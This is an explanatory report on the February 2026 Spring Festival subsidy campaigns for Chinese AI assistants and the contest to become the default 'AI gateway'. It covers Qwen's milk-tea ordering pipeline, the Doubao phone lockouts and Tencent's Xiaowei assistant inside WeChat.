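# The "AI gateway" contest behind China's 2026 Spring Festival assistant campaigns

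## The February 2026 campaigns and the claim that a gateway was at stake

Between late January and mid-March 2026, four of China's largest internet companies gave away cash, vouchers and prizes to draw people to their AI assistants over the Lunar New Year, or Spring Festival, holiday. These assistants are consumer chatbot apps that use a large language model to answer typed or spoken requests. Tencent promoted Yuanbao, Alibaba promoted Qwen, ByteDance promoted Doubao and Baidu promoted Ernie. Three of them announced budgets, totalling 4.5 billion yuan (about $650 million). On 3 February, Xinhua's *China's tech giants jockey for super AI gateways in festival offensive* (2026) presented the giveaways as part of a race to control the next "AI gateway". A week later, Semafor's *China's AI industry gears up for pivotal week* (2026) carried an analyst's comparison with the Battle of Midway, the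 1942 naval battle that turned the Pacific war against Japan.

An AI gateway is the assistant a person turns to first, which then picks the services, shops and information to answer the request. Someone who wants to see a film can open a ticketing app, which ranks the cinemas. If they ask an assistant instead, the assistant chooses and the ticketing app becomes a supplier behind it. Chinese reports usually call the gateway an "entry point" or "super entrance". Asia Society, an American non-profit with a research centre on China, prefers "default AI entrance", meaning the AI interface that consumers open first for everyday needs. It gives two reasons for wanting to own one: the owner controls the revenue that follows the request, and collects data on user behaviour that improve later models.

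Tencent and Alibaba both knew the value of such a position because each had already built its consumer services around a super app, a single app through which people message, pay, shop and use many other companies' services. WeChat and Alipay are the standard Chinese examples. Many of those other companies offer their services inside the super app through mini programs, small applications that open without installation.

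### The companies and their assistants

Tencent's older business is messaging. Tencent (2026) reports that WeChat and its mainland Chinese version, Weixin, had 1.418 billion monthly active users (MAU) at the end of 2025. MAU counts the people who open an app at least once in a given month, while daily active users (DAU) counts those who open it on a given day. Yuanbao, which runs on models including those of the Chinese startup DeepSeek, had far fewer users. Caixin Global's *China's AI App Developers Lure New Users With Digital Red Envelopes* (2026) puts it at nearly 33 million MAU in September 2025, a little over 2 percent of the WeChat figure.

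Alibaba owns the shopping platforms Taobao and Tmall, and its wider group of services includes Alipay for payment, Fliggy for travel and Amap for maps. Its Qwen app went into public beta on 17 November 2025 and passed 100 million monthly active users within two months, according to Alibaba (2026). Qwen is also the name of Alibaba's family of AI models, which Fortune (2026) describes as popular with startups because developers can download and modify them freely.

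ByteDance became known for its short-video apps, Douyin in China and TikTok abroad. It has kept most of its models proprietary and, Fortune reports, won users through product design. Its assistant, Doubao, had a long head start. According to the China newsletter Pekingnology (2026), Doubao launched in August 2023, became the country's most popular chatbot within a year, and had about 170 million monthly users by late 2025.

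Baidu runs China's main search engine, and its assistant, Ernie, had the highest reported MAU of any assistant. Baidu (2026) reported 202 million for Ernie in December 2025, against 679 million for the Baidu search app. But Pekingnology points out that the 202 million are search users who clicked an Ernie button in Baidu's search engine. That is a much weaker habit than opening a separate app to talk to an assistant, so the figure isn't comparable to Doubao's.

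### From late January to early March

The campaigns overlapped, and each company raised the stakes for the next.

- **26 January:** Baidu opened a giveaway of 500 million yuan, a day after announcing it. According to Pekingnology it ran until 12 March, well past the holiday.
- **1 February:** Tencent began handing out 1 billion yuan through Yuanbao. Xinhua counted at least 16 winners of the top prize, 10,000 yuan, on that day alone.
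- **2 February:** Alibaba pledged 3 billion yuan to promote Qwen, starting on 6 February. Reuters' *Alibaba to spend $431 million for Lunar New Year AI push* (2026) lists meals, drinks and entertainment among the things it would subsidise. The pledge was twice what Tencent and Baidu had promised together.
- **10 February:** ByteDance joined in. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Joins Alibaba, Tencent in Lunar New Year AI Giveaway War* (2026) describes an offer of cash and more than 100,000 prizes, robots and cars among them, for viewers of the state broadcaster's New Year's Eve show.
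- **14 February:** China's market regulator summoned seven large platform companies and warned them against "excessive competition", as Caixin Global's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026) records.
- **16 February:** The New Year's Eve show went out, with Doubao on screen for much of it.
- **17 February:** On New Year's Day Tencent's campaign ended, and so did the main part of Alibaba's.

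ByteDance advertised how many prizes it would give away, while its rivals advertised a sum of money. ByteDance, whose assistant had the most regular users, therefore can't be included in a ranking of the four companies by generosity.

### Why the companies chose the holiday

Asia Society's weekly bulletin *China 5* calls the Spring Festival the country's biggest moment for travel, spending and phone use, and therefore the best time to get people to open a particular assistant by default. That would be reason enough for an ordinary advertising campaign, but three features of the holiday made it especially suitable for the assistant campaigns.

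People already expect to receive money at New Year in red packets, which are gifts of cash in red envelopes, typically from older relatives to younger ones. *The red envelope war*, from the Swiss business school IMD, traces the custom back more than 500 years. Chinese apps have given out digital versions since 2014, when Tencent used them to get people to link their bank cards to WeChat. EyeShenzhen (2026) reports that Tencent picked 26 January for the trial launch of a social feature in Yuanbao because WeChat's red packets had launched on that day 12 years earlier. Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, said he hoped to recreate the WeChat success, according to Zheng's *ByteDance, Other Chinese Tech Giants Target Lunar New Year TV Galas*, a report for the financial news service Yicai.

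The custom also makes small sums acceptable. Most of the packets were worth only a few cents, according to AFP's *Chinese tech giants trade cash for AI buzz* (2026). They had to be small because Tencent's billion yuan, divided among all of WeChat's users, would come to about 0.7 yuan each, or ten US cents. A large top prize and many tiny ones can still get a great many people to install an app.

The Spring Festival Gala, the state broadcaster's New Year's Eve variety show, is China's most watched programme. Chan and Segal (2020), in *Games, Memes, and Giveaways*, a post for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, credited it with over a billion viewers. The official figures for 2026, which Pekingnology reproduces, are lower: an average of about 325 million people watching or listening at any minute, a peak above 400 million, and 79 percent of the national television audience. Presumably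 the billion counts everyone who caught any part of the show. The smaller figure is more relevant to a company that wants people to pick up their phones at the same moment. ByteDance was the gala's exclusive AI cloud partner, while Baidu and Alibaba tied their campaigns to regional broadcasters' galas.

Family gatherings mattered because they could introduce assistants to people who had not yet tried one. China had 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 37 percent of the population by the official internet research centre's measure. Zheng believes the first wave of adoption was largely over by the time of the campaigns. According to Caixin Global's account of the subsidy war, the companies wanted to reach older people and residents of smaller cities, who have tended to adopt new technology later. At New Year, younger relatives who work in the big cities travel home to them with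 the apps already on their phones.

The companies also remembered the 2025 holiday, when DeepSeek startled the industry with a cheap model that matched American rivals, despite having nothing like the marketing budget of Tencent or Alibaba. In 2026 ByteDance and Alibaba both planned to release new models around the holiday, as Asia Society noted at the time, so they had something to show the people their spending attracted.

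### What Xinhua reported

The 3 February report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, opens with two claims. They need to be assessed separately because different evidence would count against each.

Xinhua wrote that the companies were competing for users' attention and "control over the next-generation AI gateway". It compared the campaigns to the fight over mobile payment more than a decade earlier, but said this time the winner would have the main way into everything from ordering coffee to booking a holiday. This was Xinhua's own description of the contest.

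The other is about timing. According to Xinhua, the companies were "betting" that 2026 would be the year in which AI agents "evolve from novelties into indispensable daily tools". An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as choosing, ordering and paying, instead of only answering. In Xinhua's example, a user tells Qwen that they want to watch a film nearby, and the app recommends a cinema, books the seat and takes payment through Alipay. Xinhua attributed the bet to the companies and made no prediction itself, so its report would not be wrong if the bet failed.

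To support the gateway claim, the report cites two experts and an industry report that it does not name. Chen Jianguang, a partner at the accounting firm EY, expected agents on phones to push ordinary apps into the background. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said that an agent at the level of the operating system would become "the new gatekeeper of user access" once it controlled where traffic goes. Both are talking about agents built into the phone, whereas the red packets promoted apps that a person has to download and remember to open, or in Baidu's case a feature inside such an app. An app can also be a gateway, but only for as long as people keep going to it first. An agent in the operating system is there either way. Some of the companies were working on built-in agents too, and Zheng mentions that ByteDance had begun limited sales of a prototype phone with Doubao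 inside. Still, the experts' remarks support the value of a gateway in general and offer little evidence on whether a chatbot app could become one.

The bet on agents is easier to check because the companies had been talking about their plans. It fits Alibaba very well. In its 15 January announcement, the company described a move from "AI that responds" to "AI that acts", and it had linked Qwen to its shopping, payment and travel services for that purpose. The bet also fits ByteDance. Pekingnology notes that the company billed Doubao 2.0, released just before the holiday, as an upgrade for the "agent era".

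Tencent fits less easily into the supposed race to own a single AI entrance. According to Xinhua's own report, Ma doubted that users want a one-size-fits-all "AI suite". Zheng adds that Ma had ruled out a central AI entrance in WeChat and preferred to let people decide when and where to switch AI features on. Tencent could take this position more easily than most companies because people were opening WeChat anyway. Baidu tied its rewards to photo search and AI video, which are useful features but hardly agents. So it is fair to say that two of the four companies were betting on agents, but that description fits Tencent and Baidu only loosely.

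Xinhua is a state news agency, so its account is likely to be upbeat. The report connects the contest with the government's drive to raise domestic consumption, and two of the people it quotes work for a consultancy under the industry ministry. But it also warns that subsidies alone won't secure a lasting advantage, and cites DeepSeek's rise as proof. The state's messages were also mixed, since the market regulator told platform companies to restrain themselves eleven days after the report.

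China Daily's *Tech giants jockey for super AI gateways in festival campaign* (2026) reprinted the same text on 6 February with a credit to Xinhua, and CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international arm, ran a shorter version without the comparison to mobile payment. Both are copies of one report, so they add no independent support to it.

### The Midway comparison

Semafor, an American news site, said in a short item on 10 February that the Chinese AI industry was approaching what might be its most pivotal week of the year. It quoted "a Chinese tech analyst" who had likened the fight over the AI market to the Battle of Midway, "a turning point in the bigger war", and added, "Once lost, they might lose the entire future."

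Semafor does not give the analyst's name, employer or publication, so readers cannot look up the analyst's record or see what argument surrounded the two sentences in the original. The word "might" could have been an important qualification there. It is also unclear which companies the analyst meant. Semafor introduces the quotation by saying that "the three" have long competed, and the three it has just listed are Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance. That list omits Tencent, whose billion yuan leads Xinhua's account.

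The comparison also goes well beyond what Xinhua said. Xinhua said that a gateway was worth fighting for, while the analyst said that a loser might never recover. The analyst's claim is about how hard it would be to win users back later, and it could be false even if the gateway proved as valuable as everyone hoped.

Other observers of the campaigns used milder language. Li and Zhang (2026), in *田丰:马年春节“十亿元红包”,抢夺AI电商新入口!*, interviewed the analyst Tian Feng for the state-run newspaper Global Times in late January. Tian agreed that traffic was moving quickly from traditional apps to a new AI entry point, and thought the red packets served to connect people's wallets to an agent so that later purchases would go through smoothly. Tian also used a military image, but called the holiday the first big battle between Yuanbao, Qwen and Doubao, which implies that more would follow.

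There was also doubt about what the winner would get. Semafor's *Chinese AI apps turn to cash handouts to lure users* (2026), published two weeks before the Midway item, cited an analyst at the research firm Trivium China who argued that nobody had yet worked out a business model for AI in China. The analyst said the consumer apps offered subscriptions, "but nobody's paying for them."

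## How an assistant turns a request into a paid order

Alibaba wanted people to buy other things through the Qwen app, and its plans did not depend on subscriptions. In February 2026 the product it pushed hardest was milk tea. Wu Jia, an Alibaba vice president, had demonstrated the idea at a launch event on 15 January by asking Qwen for 40 cups of bubble tea from a local chain. According to Alibaba, the app placed the order through Taobao Instant Commerce (the group's fast local delivery service), applied the discounts and paid. The tea arrived shortly afterwards.

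### From the first message to the delivery

A customer starts with a message such as "I want to order a milk tea", the example in Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026). The language model first has to find out which drink the person wants, where they are and how they like their tea, either by asking or by using details already in the account.

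Alibaba did not explain in January what steps Qwen takes internally to turn a request into an order. Meituan, its main rival in food delivery, has a similar assistant called Xiaotuan, and *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on testing Xiaotuan, describes how it handles a request. The model identifies stated and implied conditions, such as budget or party size, and prompts the user for more detail if necessary. It then searches for shops and looks up menus and stock. If the results are too few or out of date, it rewords the search and tries again. Finally, it writes an answer with cards for shops or deals that the user can tap to buy.

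A language model needs another program to look up a tea shop's stock. The model writes a short structured instruction, called a tool call, and the program carries it out and sends back the result. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated errands, includes an example in which a user asks for *tong sui*, a Cantonese sweet soup. The agent made one call to search for the product and another to turn the user's home address into map coordinates. It then ordered from the first plausible shop without making a third call to check the shop's rating, even though the user had only ever bought from shops rated 4.3 or higher.

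Qwen sends the calls to Taobao Instant Commerce, which returns nearby shops, drinks and prices. Qwen shows some of these in the chat, and the user picks a drink and says how they want it. Michigan Public reports that existing Alipay users don't have to type an address because Qwen already has it.

Liu and Rosala's *4 Design Lessons from China's Qwen AI Agent* examines how people order through the assistant. A summary of the study, *Redundant Entry Points Fix Low Discoverability*, describes six Chinese participants aged 18 to 45. They could type a request or press a "Qwen's Treat" button and choose a category, and the app would then write the message for them. The "Milk Tea & Catering" category sometimes produced a request for noodles. After the first exchange, the screens looked much like a delivery app, with item lists and product pages, and participants became more confident. They were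 less happy when Qwen displayed their full address, saved in Taobao, before they had chosen a drink. Two went back to ordinary apps because they worried about how much of their data Qwen could access.

The user has to confirm the order before any money moves. This matters because the price can rise after it first appears on the screen. One milk tea in the study went from 1.6 yuan to 10.2 yuan once delivery and packaging charges were added. Alipay then verifies the user and takes the payment inside the chat, under a shared set of rules for passing orders and payments between assistants and shopping platforms. The Paypers' *Alipay rolls out the Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol in China* (2026) describes these rules. They also allow the user to set conditions in advance, such as a spending limit and preferred merchants, and let the AI buy without asking again. After payment, the shop makes the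 tea and a rider delivers it, as with any other order.

The model handles language and judgement. It interprets the request, chooses what to look up, narrows the results and writes the replies. Ordinary software searches the shops, calculates the discounts, verifies the user, moves the money and dispatches the rider. Either could rank the shops, because a search system usually orders them before a model selects from them. An outsider can't tell which one put a particular shop at the top.

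### The services behind Qwen

In January, Alibaba connected five services to Qwen. Alibaba's description shows that the app could do far more with some than with others.

| Service | What it offers | What Qwen could do with it in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taobao Instant Commerce | Fast delivery from local shops | Place an order, apply discounts and complete payment in the chat |
| Taobao | Online shopping | Recommend products in a few categories; the user went to Taobao to buy |
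| Alipay | Payment and everyday services | Pay for Taobao Instant Commerce orders; guide users through public services such as passport renewal |
| Fliggy | Travel | Plan trips and book flights, hotels and attractions |
| Amap | Maps | Give routes and navigation |

Hangzhou government's *World's first 'comprehensive AI shopper' debuts in Hangzhou* (2026) counts more than 400 functions across these services, over 50 of them government services. But Qwen could take a purchase through to payment in the chat only for deliveries from local shops. Alibaba added three more services for the February campaign, Wang (2026) writes on the company's news site, Alizila: the grocery chain Freshippo, the online grocer Tmall Supermarket and the ticketing platform Damai. The full Taobao and Tmall catalogue of over 4 billion products followed in May, according to Alibaba (2026).

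### Who controls the order

When a customer asks Qwen for tea, Qwen makes some of the choices the customer would otherwise make, starting with where to look. It searches Alibaba's delivery platform, so a tea shop that sells only through Meituan won't appear, however close it is. Qwen also determines how many shops the customer sees and in what order. According to *Redundant Entry Points Fix Low Discoverability*, Qwen showed recommended shops one at a time without showing how many there were, and some participants assumed the choice was small and switched apps. When shops appear one at a time, being first is worth far more to a shop than it would be on a long list.

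The choice of assistant also determines the payment service. Alipay was the only one Alibaba announced for purchases in the chat, so Tencent's WeChat Pay had no part in them.

The assistant's owner also keeps a record of what the person wanted. A tea shop sees only an order for one cup, while Alibaba has the Qwen conversation that led to it, including the options the person turned down and, for a larger purchase, perhaps the budget and the occasion. By May, Alibaba was using order history to shape Qwen's recommendations, and it planned to alert users when something they buy regularly was running low. Such an alert would reach customers before they thought to search, and so before a competing shop could win the order. The *tong sui* test shows that this record can affect the choice of merchant. The agent that ignored ratings had retrieved only a few passages from past conversations, none of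 which mentioned the user's standard. Two other versions, one with a summary of the user's preferences and one with the full history, took the standard into account.

Companies that run search engines, apps and app stores already have some of this control. The Next Web's *China's tech giants are replacing the search bar with AI shopping agents* (2026) describes the usual way of shopping online in China as typing keywords and scrolling through a grid of listings. The platform ranks those listings, but shoppers can still see the rivals further down. An app's owner has more freedom to promote what it likes on the home page, but only to people who have already opened the app. An app store controls which apps people can install, but not which tea shop they use afterwards. An assistant can choose the service, narrow down the shops and promote one of them within a single request. Alipay's *Exploration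 and Practice of Agent Interconnection* (2026), a set of slides for a web standards meeting, uses the term "master agent" for an assistant in this position, which calls on other agents for the services it needs.

In February, though, Qwen had less control than that term suggests. Users still picked the shop, saw the price and approved the payment, on screens modelled on delivery apps. This made Qwen more like a delivery app with a chat box than an agent that shops for the user.

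The assistant has more control when the user gives permission before the final choice. Alipay introduced a limited version of this on Taobao in May. In the example from The Paypers' *Alipay AI Pay launches delegated purchasing on Taobao*, a shopper asks for leggings at a target price and verifies their identity. The AI then watches prices and places the order by itself. Each permission covers one purchase. Alipay has also added an "AI Wallet" where people can manage and review what agents spend for them.

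### The overload on 6 February

Alibaba began handing out 25-yuan tea vouchers on 6 February, and Qwen failed under the demand the same day. Caixin Global's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026) reports 5 million orders within five hours and more than 10 million within nine. Pekingnology adds that Qwen had taken 1 million orders by the third hour, which implies an average of more than 500 orders a second over the next two hours.

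*Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in several parts of China could not open the campaign page, and that Alibaba said it was "urgently adding resources". Alibaba also briefly stopped issuing coupons. *China's AI freebies are a show of fear and greed* (2026), an opinion column in the Oman Observer, mentions a plea to bargain hunters to give the app a break. This points to a shortage of capacity, and neither account describes the model misunderstanding what people wanted.

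The tea shops were a separate bottleneck, because Alibaba could add servers within hours but the shops had only the staff on shift. Michigan Public mentions chaos in some of them, and Caixin Global published a photograph of delivery drivers queuing outside one in Zhengzhou. If 10 million orders had been spread evenly across the more than 300,000 shops that accepted the voucher, each would have received about 33 in nine hours, which many could probably have managed. The orders must therefore have been very uneven. Perhaps people asked for the same famous chains, or Qwen kept showing the same shops first. The second explanation would be a direct result of Qwen's control over ranking, but the published figures don't separate the two.

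### What the holiday figures count

Qwen handled nearly 200 million orders over the holiday, according to the Hangzhou government's *Qwen manages nearly 200 million AI orders during Spring Festival* (2026). They included 55 million cups of milk tea, 35.16 million of fruit tea and 11.38 million of coffee, along with more than 3,000 tonnes of eggs. The drinks total about 102 million cups, or roughly half of all orders if most drink orders were for one cup.

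The pace of orders fell quickly. Wang reports more than 120 million orders in the first six days, from 6 to 11 February, or about 20 million a day. If the holiday total covers orders through 23 February, when the figures came out, the average for the remaining days was under 7 million a day. Caixin Global reports that more than 130 million people had used Qwen's shopping features by 17 February, which suggests a typical customer ordered once or twice.

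Travel bookings grew by much larger percentages. According to a review of the campaigns by the investment bank Morgan Stanley, summarised in Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026), orders through Qwen rose 540 percent for flights, 161 percent for hotels and 2,429 percent for attraction tickets from the month before. China Daily's *AI-supported services score big in holiday season* (2026) cites Fliggy as reporting that its AI-generated orders had increased more than eightfold from pre-holiday levels and AI ticket bookings more than 24 times. Fliggy's ticket figure is probably Morgan Stanley's 2,429 percent expressed as a multiple.

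None of these increases was published with the starting number of bookings. Qwen had offered travel booking for less than a month before the campaign, so the starting number may have been tiny. People also travel more at New Year, whichever app they use. The percentages are therefore weak evidence that many people booked their holidays through an AI.

Alipay's AI Pay takes payment when someone buys through an AI agent. Alipay (2026) announced that the service had handled more than 120 million transactions in a week, and Ant Group (2026), which operates Alipay, later gave the dates as 5 to 11 February. China Daily reports the 120 million as a monthly figure, which looks like a mistake given Ant Group's dates. Ant Group also said that AI Pay had passed 100 million users on 23 February. Qwen took 120 million orders in six days that almost coincide with Alipay's week, so the two totals probably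 describe mostly the same purchases, although AI Pay also works outside Qwen, for instance in Luckin Coffee's mini program and on smart glasses.

In these figures, an "AI order" is any purchase made through an AI product, however little the AI did. Someone who discussed gifts with Qwen for ten minutes before buying counts the same as someone who pressed a button, tapped through a menu and paid. The Hangzhou government says a Qwen purchase usually takes two to three turns of conversation, so most people probably didn't ask it for much advice.

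The orders are also weak evidence of whether people liked buying this way. According to Pekingnology, the voucher worked only for orders in Qwen's chat box, so anyone who wanted the free tea had to use the assistant. Better evidence would come from people who chose Qwen when a delivery app offered the same price. The little evidence available on people's habits suggests a preference for delivery apps. Five of the six participants in Liu and Rosala's study turned first to ordinary delivery apps for milk tea, and even the frequent chatbot users among them saw chatbots as a place to ask questions. Six people are far too few to settle the matter, but the usage data are consistent with the study. Wallstreetcn reports that average daily time per user in Qwen fell from 6.3 minutes before the campaign to a low of 3 minutes during it, which Morgan Stanley took as a sign that people were mainly redeeming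 coupons.

Wu rejected the idea that the campaign was only a subsidy. In an interview that Tiger Brokers republished, he called these purchases AI's first real involvement in how consumers decide and pay. He has a good case on paying, since Qwen and Alipay handled a very large number of transactions. It is harder to credit the AI with much of the decision, because customers came for the free tea.

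Older customers may be Alibaba's best evidence. Wang reports that about 1.56 million people aged 60 and above made their first online purchase through Qwen during those six days. Some of them may well find it easier to talk to an app than to navigate one. But Alibaba also rewarded users for each new user they recruited, so a visiting grandchild could have set up the app and placed the order.

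## How an assistant gets into other companies' apps

Qwen could sell so much tea because Alibaba owned both the delivery platform and the payment service. Most people in China, though, use apps from several rival companies, such as WeChat for messaging, Meituan for ordering lunch and Douyin for watching videos. To be a general gateway, an assistant has to act inside apps that other companies own, and some of those companies have their own assistants to promote.

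It can do so in three ways, which differ mainly in whose permission the assistant needs.

| Route | What the assistant does | Who has to agree | How others can block it | Chinese example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen control | Reads the screen and simulates taps | The user and usually the phone maker | The app hides its screen, demands a human check or logs the user out | Doubao phone assistant |
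| Mini program calls | Opens another company's mini program and works through it | The super app's owner, the developer and the user | The super app's owner keeps outside assistants away, or the developer declines to connect | Xiaowei in WeChat |
| Agent-to-agent requests | Hands the task to another company's agent | Both companies and the user | Either company refuses, or accepts only a few kinds of request | Phone assistants passing commands to WeChat, a simple version |

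### Screen control and the Doubao phone

Suppose a user tells their phone to book a car to the office. The assistant takes a screenshot, and a vision model finds the icon of a ride-hailing app. The model then outputs an action, such as a tap at a certain point or text to type, and the phone's software performs it. The assistant takes another screenshot to check the result and chooses the next action, repeating this process until it reaches the booking button. Each step takes time, and an unexpected pop-up can disrupt the whole sequence.

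In principle this works with any app a person can use, and the app's developer doesn't have to build anything or even know about it. But Android lets one app press buttons in another only if the user switches on an accessibility service, a feature meant for people with disabilities, or the phone's maker gives the software a system-level permission. ByteDance needed a phone maker to get the system-level permission, and found one in ZTE, which owns the Nubia brand.

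On 1 December 2025 ByteDance released a technology preview of the Doubao phone assistant on the Nubia M153, which sold for 3,499 yuan (about $500). The assistant could carry out tasks across several apps, such as comparing a product's price in different shopping apps and then ordering it. Within days, some buyers reported that WeChat had logged them out or warned them of an abnormal login. Others ran into warnings and refusals in banking apps and in Alibaba's Taobao and Alipay.

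Tencent said it had taken no special action and that the phone had probably set off WeChat's existing security checks. ByteDance denied doing anything improper. It said that users had to authorise the assistant before it could operate the phone, and that they took over for payments and identity checks. It still switched off the WeChat functions. On 5 December it also restricted the assistant in banking and payment apps, in some games, and in tasks that collect the rewards apps offer to active users.

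App owners had reasonable security grounds for locking assistants out. A fraud-detection system can't easily distinguish an assistant operating a phone from a thief operating it remotely. An assistant that reads the screen also sees messages from people who never agreed to let an AI read them. But app owners had a commercial motive too, since people who never look at an app don't see its advertisements or recommendations. Chang (2026) writes in *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* that Tencent had long restricted outside assistants from navigating deep into WeChat because it preferred to keep users inside its own system. Either motive would have led to the same lockout, so the lockout alone doesn't show which mattered more.

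It did show how easily an app can defeat screen control. Android lets an app mark a window as secure, which makes ordinary screenshots of it come out blank. The app can also look for signs of automation and demand a face scan when it finds them. The harshest option is suspending the user's account. This is very effective for WeChat, because few people would risk losing an account that can hold their contacts, years of conversations and some of their money for the convenience of automation.

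ByteDance released a consumer version on 14 September 2026, nine months after the preview. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times report, describes an assistant that emphasizes stability more than the preview did. Users can call it up by voice or with a dedicated AI key. The assistant's ability to operate the phone was still in beta. It uses both simulated taps and what the company calls supported tools, which are presumably connections that an app or the phone provides for the purpose. If so, ByteDance was relying less on taps that app owners hadn't approved.

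Two days later Nubia was due to launch the NaviX Ultra, a phone with the assistant built in, which it billed as the world's first "AI agent smartphone". But the telecom observer Ma Jihua told the Global Times that the assistant was "not enough to reshape the industry" and that its future would depend partly on deeper integration with apps. App owners can withhold that integration.

### Mini program calls and Xiaowei

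Tencent owns WeChat, so it didn't need anyone's permission to put an assistant inside it. The assistant is called Xiaowei, which Caixin's *China Tech Giants Battle to Build the Ultimate AI Concierge* (2026) translates as "Little WeChat". It is separate from Yuanbao, the app Tencent promoted with red packets in February.

WeChat's mini programs already cover much of what a person might ask an assistant to do, such as ordering lunch, hailing a taxi or registering at a hospital. According to the business news site Caijing, in *微信AI助手“小微”来了* (2026), 973 million people a month were using them by the end of March 2026. Users had to find each mini program by searching for its name, scanning a code or following a link. Xiaowei, WeChat's AI assistant, lets them describe what they want and finds the mini program.

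The developers of these mini programs are other companies, so Tencent needed a way to bring them in. On 8 June it published rules for connecting to what it calls WeChat's AI ecosystem. IT Home's *微信AI助手“小微”灰度上线* (2026) describes two options:

- **Automatic mode:** WeChat's platform analyses the mini program's existing pages and works out how to operate them. The developer has little to build.
- **Developer mode:** The developer builds the connection and so has more say over what the assistant can do. According to 卫夕指北, in *微信6年来最大改版*, an essay by a Chinese technology commentator, the mini program can then supply small components that appear inside the Xiaowei conversation, so the user doesn't have to leave it.

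STAR Market Daily's *微信“小微”来了！* (2026) lists the delivery platform Meituan, the online retailer JD.com, the travel agency Ctrip and the shopping app Dewu among the first companies to announce that they would connect to Xiaowei. Meituan and JD.com compete with Alibaba, and no Alibaba company appears on that list. A tea shop that sells only through Meituan doesn't show up in Qwen, but Xiaowei could reach it.

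The Chinese news site Jiemian (界面新闻) tried this out in *微信迎来史上最大更新*. A user asks for a drink from the tea chain Heytea and says how much sugar and ice they want. Xiaowei lets the user choose between Heytea's own mini program and Meituan's, then fills in the order, and the user confirms the payment. In a similar test, Zheng's *Chinese Super App WeChat Starts Testing AI Assistant for Ordering Takeout* (2026) reports that Xiaowei took about a minute to produce a link to the right drink. Someone who knows the mini program could probably order about as quickly by hand.

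Xiaowei did worse with travel than with delivery. Jiemian found that it could handle delivery mini programs, where the home page is little more than a search box and a list of shops. The user had to step in repeatedly with the travel services Ctrip and Qunar, whose home pages are full of banners, pop-ups and recommendations. Ctrip was one of the first companies to sign up, so a developer's consent doesn't guarantee that the assistant can complete the task.

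These difficulties are typical of software that works by reading the screen, and 卫夕指北 found that Xiaowei still handled many tasks this way. To book a cinema ticket, for example, the user had to open the mini program for the last step. So Tencent's assistant was using much the same technique that had got Doubao into trouble in December, although it did so inside Tencent's own app and under rules Tencent had written for developers. This weakens any objection to screen control as such, but Tencent can fairly argue that it can supervise its own assistant in a way it can't supervise ByteDance's.

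Developers had very little time to build proper connections, because the test began twelve days after Tencent published the rules. 卫夕指北 suspects that Tencent was holding back on purpose to protect developers from becoming mere back-end services for the assistant. That may be true, but the short preparation time is a simpler explanation.

Some developers may not want to let an assistant into their apps. Chen Yuming, a mini program developer whom Jiemian interviewed, expects a split between two kinds of service. Weather reports, translation and document tools only need to return a good result, so their developers lose little if nobody opens the page. Shops, education and online communities depend on people spending time with them and learning to trust them. A shop still gets the order if it comes through Xiaowei, but the customer hasn't browsed anything else. Chen thinks developers will focus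 less on page views and more on how often the assistant calls their services and completes the task. If so, they will depend on Tencent for traffic even more than they do now.

Users keep some control as well. When Caijing asked Xiaowei to send a contact a 9.9 yuan red packet, Xiaowei produced a card with the details, and the user had to check them and enter a password. Xiaowei also shows a confirmation card before sending a message. It can't search old conversations by itself, and it reads a chat only when the user calls up Xiaowei from within that chat. On 17 June, WeChat Pay introduced a payment card for purchases by AI agents.

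The main model behind Xiaowei is WeLM, which the WeChat team developed itself, and DeepSeek answers some of the requests. STAR Market Daily took this from Xiaowei's description of itself. Chatbots often get such details wrong, but Tencent's customer service also told the newspaper that the assistant used several models, some of Tencent's own and some open-source. Stanciuc (2026), in *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout*, describes the same split between WeLM and DeepSeek.

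### How far Xiaowei had got by November

Tencent had hoped to move faster. In March, CnTechPost's *Tencent reportedly plans WeChat AI agent to automate daily tasks* relayed a report by The Information, an American technology publication, that Tencent would start testing in the middle of the year and give the assistant to all WeChat users in the third quarter. People who knew about the project warned that the date could slip if the assistant wasn't ready. Testing started on time. Some users saw Xiaowei on 20 June, and WeChat announced the test two days later. Stanciuc was still reporting the third-quarter target then.

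Tencent missed it, and its results of 18 November, 腾讯控股's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), describe Xiaowei as still in limited testing, with more users, more uses and closer links to mini programs and merchants' shops inside WeChat.

On the earnings call that day, Tencent gave its first user figure for the test, saying that 30 million people a day were interacting with Xiaowei. 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*, adds that they could now reach it from more than 30 places in WeChat, including the feed of friends' posts and the short-video section. The commentator calculates that 30 million is about 2 percent of WeChat's 1.449 billion monthly users. This is a fair measure of how much of WeChat's audience Xiaowei had reached, but weak evidence of whether people liked it. Judging that would require comparing the 30 million with the number of people who had access, which Tencent didn't give. It is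 also unclear how many of them asked Xiaowei to order something and how many only wanted an article summarised.

Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said on the call that Xiaowei was deliberately less powerful than Muse, Meta's assistant. He said Tencent wanted to give every WeChat user something adequate first and improve it later, and he expected Xiaowei to match Muse in a year or 18 months. According to 钛媒体's report of the same call, *腾讯刘炽平谈“小微”*, Lau also said that Xiaowei needed more connections within the WeChat ecosystem and that these would take time. A better model alone can't supply those connections. Even Tencent, which owns WeChat, has to wait for thousands of developers to add them or rely on Xiaowei reading the screens of their apps.

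### Passing a request from one agent to another

An assistant can also ask another company's agent to do the work instead of using that company's app itself. Google published a set of rules for this, called Agent2Agent, in April 2025. The company that offers a service publishes a description of its agent, which lists what the agent can do, where to send requests and how to prove that the sender has permission. The user's assistant reads the description and sends a task, such as booking a table for four at seven o'clock. The restaurant's agent accepts or rejects the task, and asks for more information if it needs any. At the end it returns a result, which the assistant shows to the user.

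This arrangement suits the company receiving the request far better than screen control does. The company decides which tasks to accept and how much to reveal about prices or stock, and it can stop serving a particular assistant at any time. The user gets a more reliable connection but may see less. When an assistant requests a recommendation from a restaurant platform's agent, it gets only what the platform chose to recommend, not all the listings it could have read on the screen.

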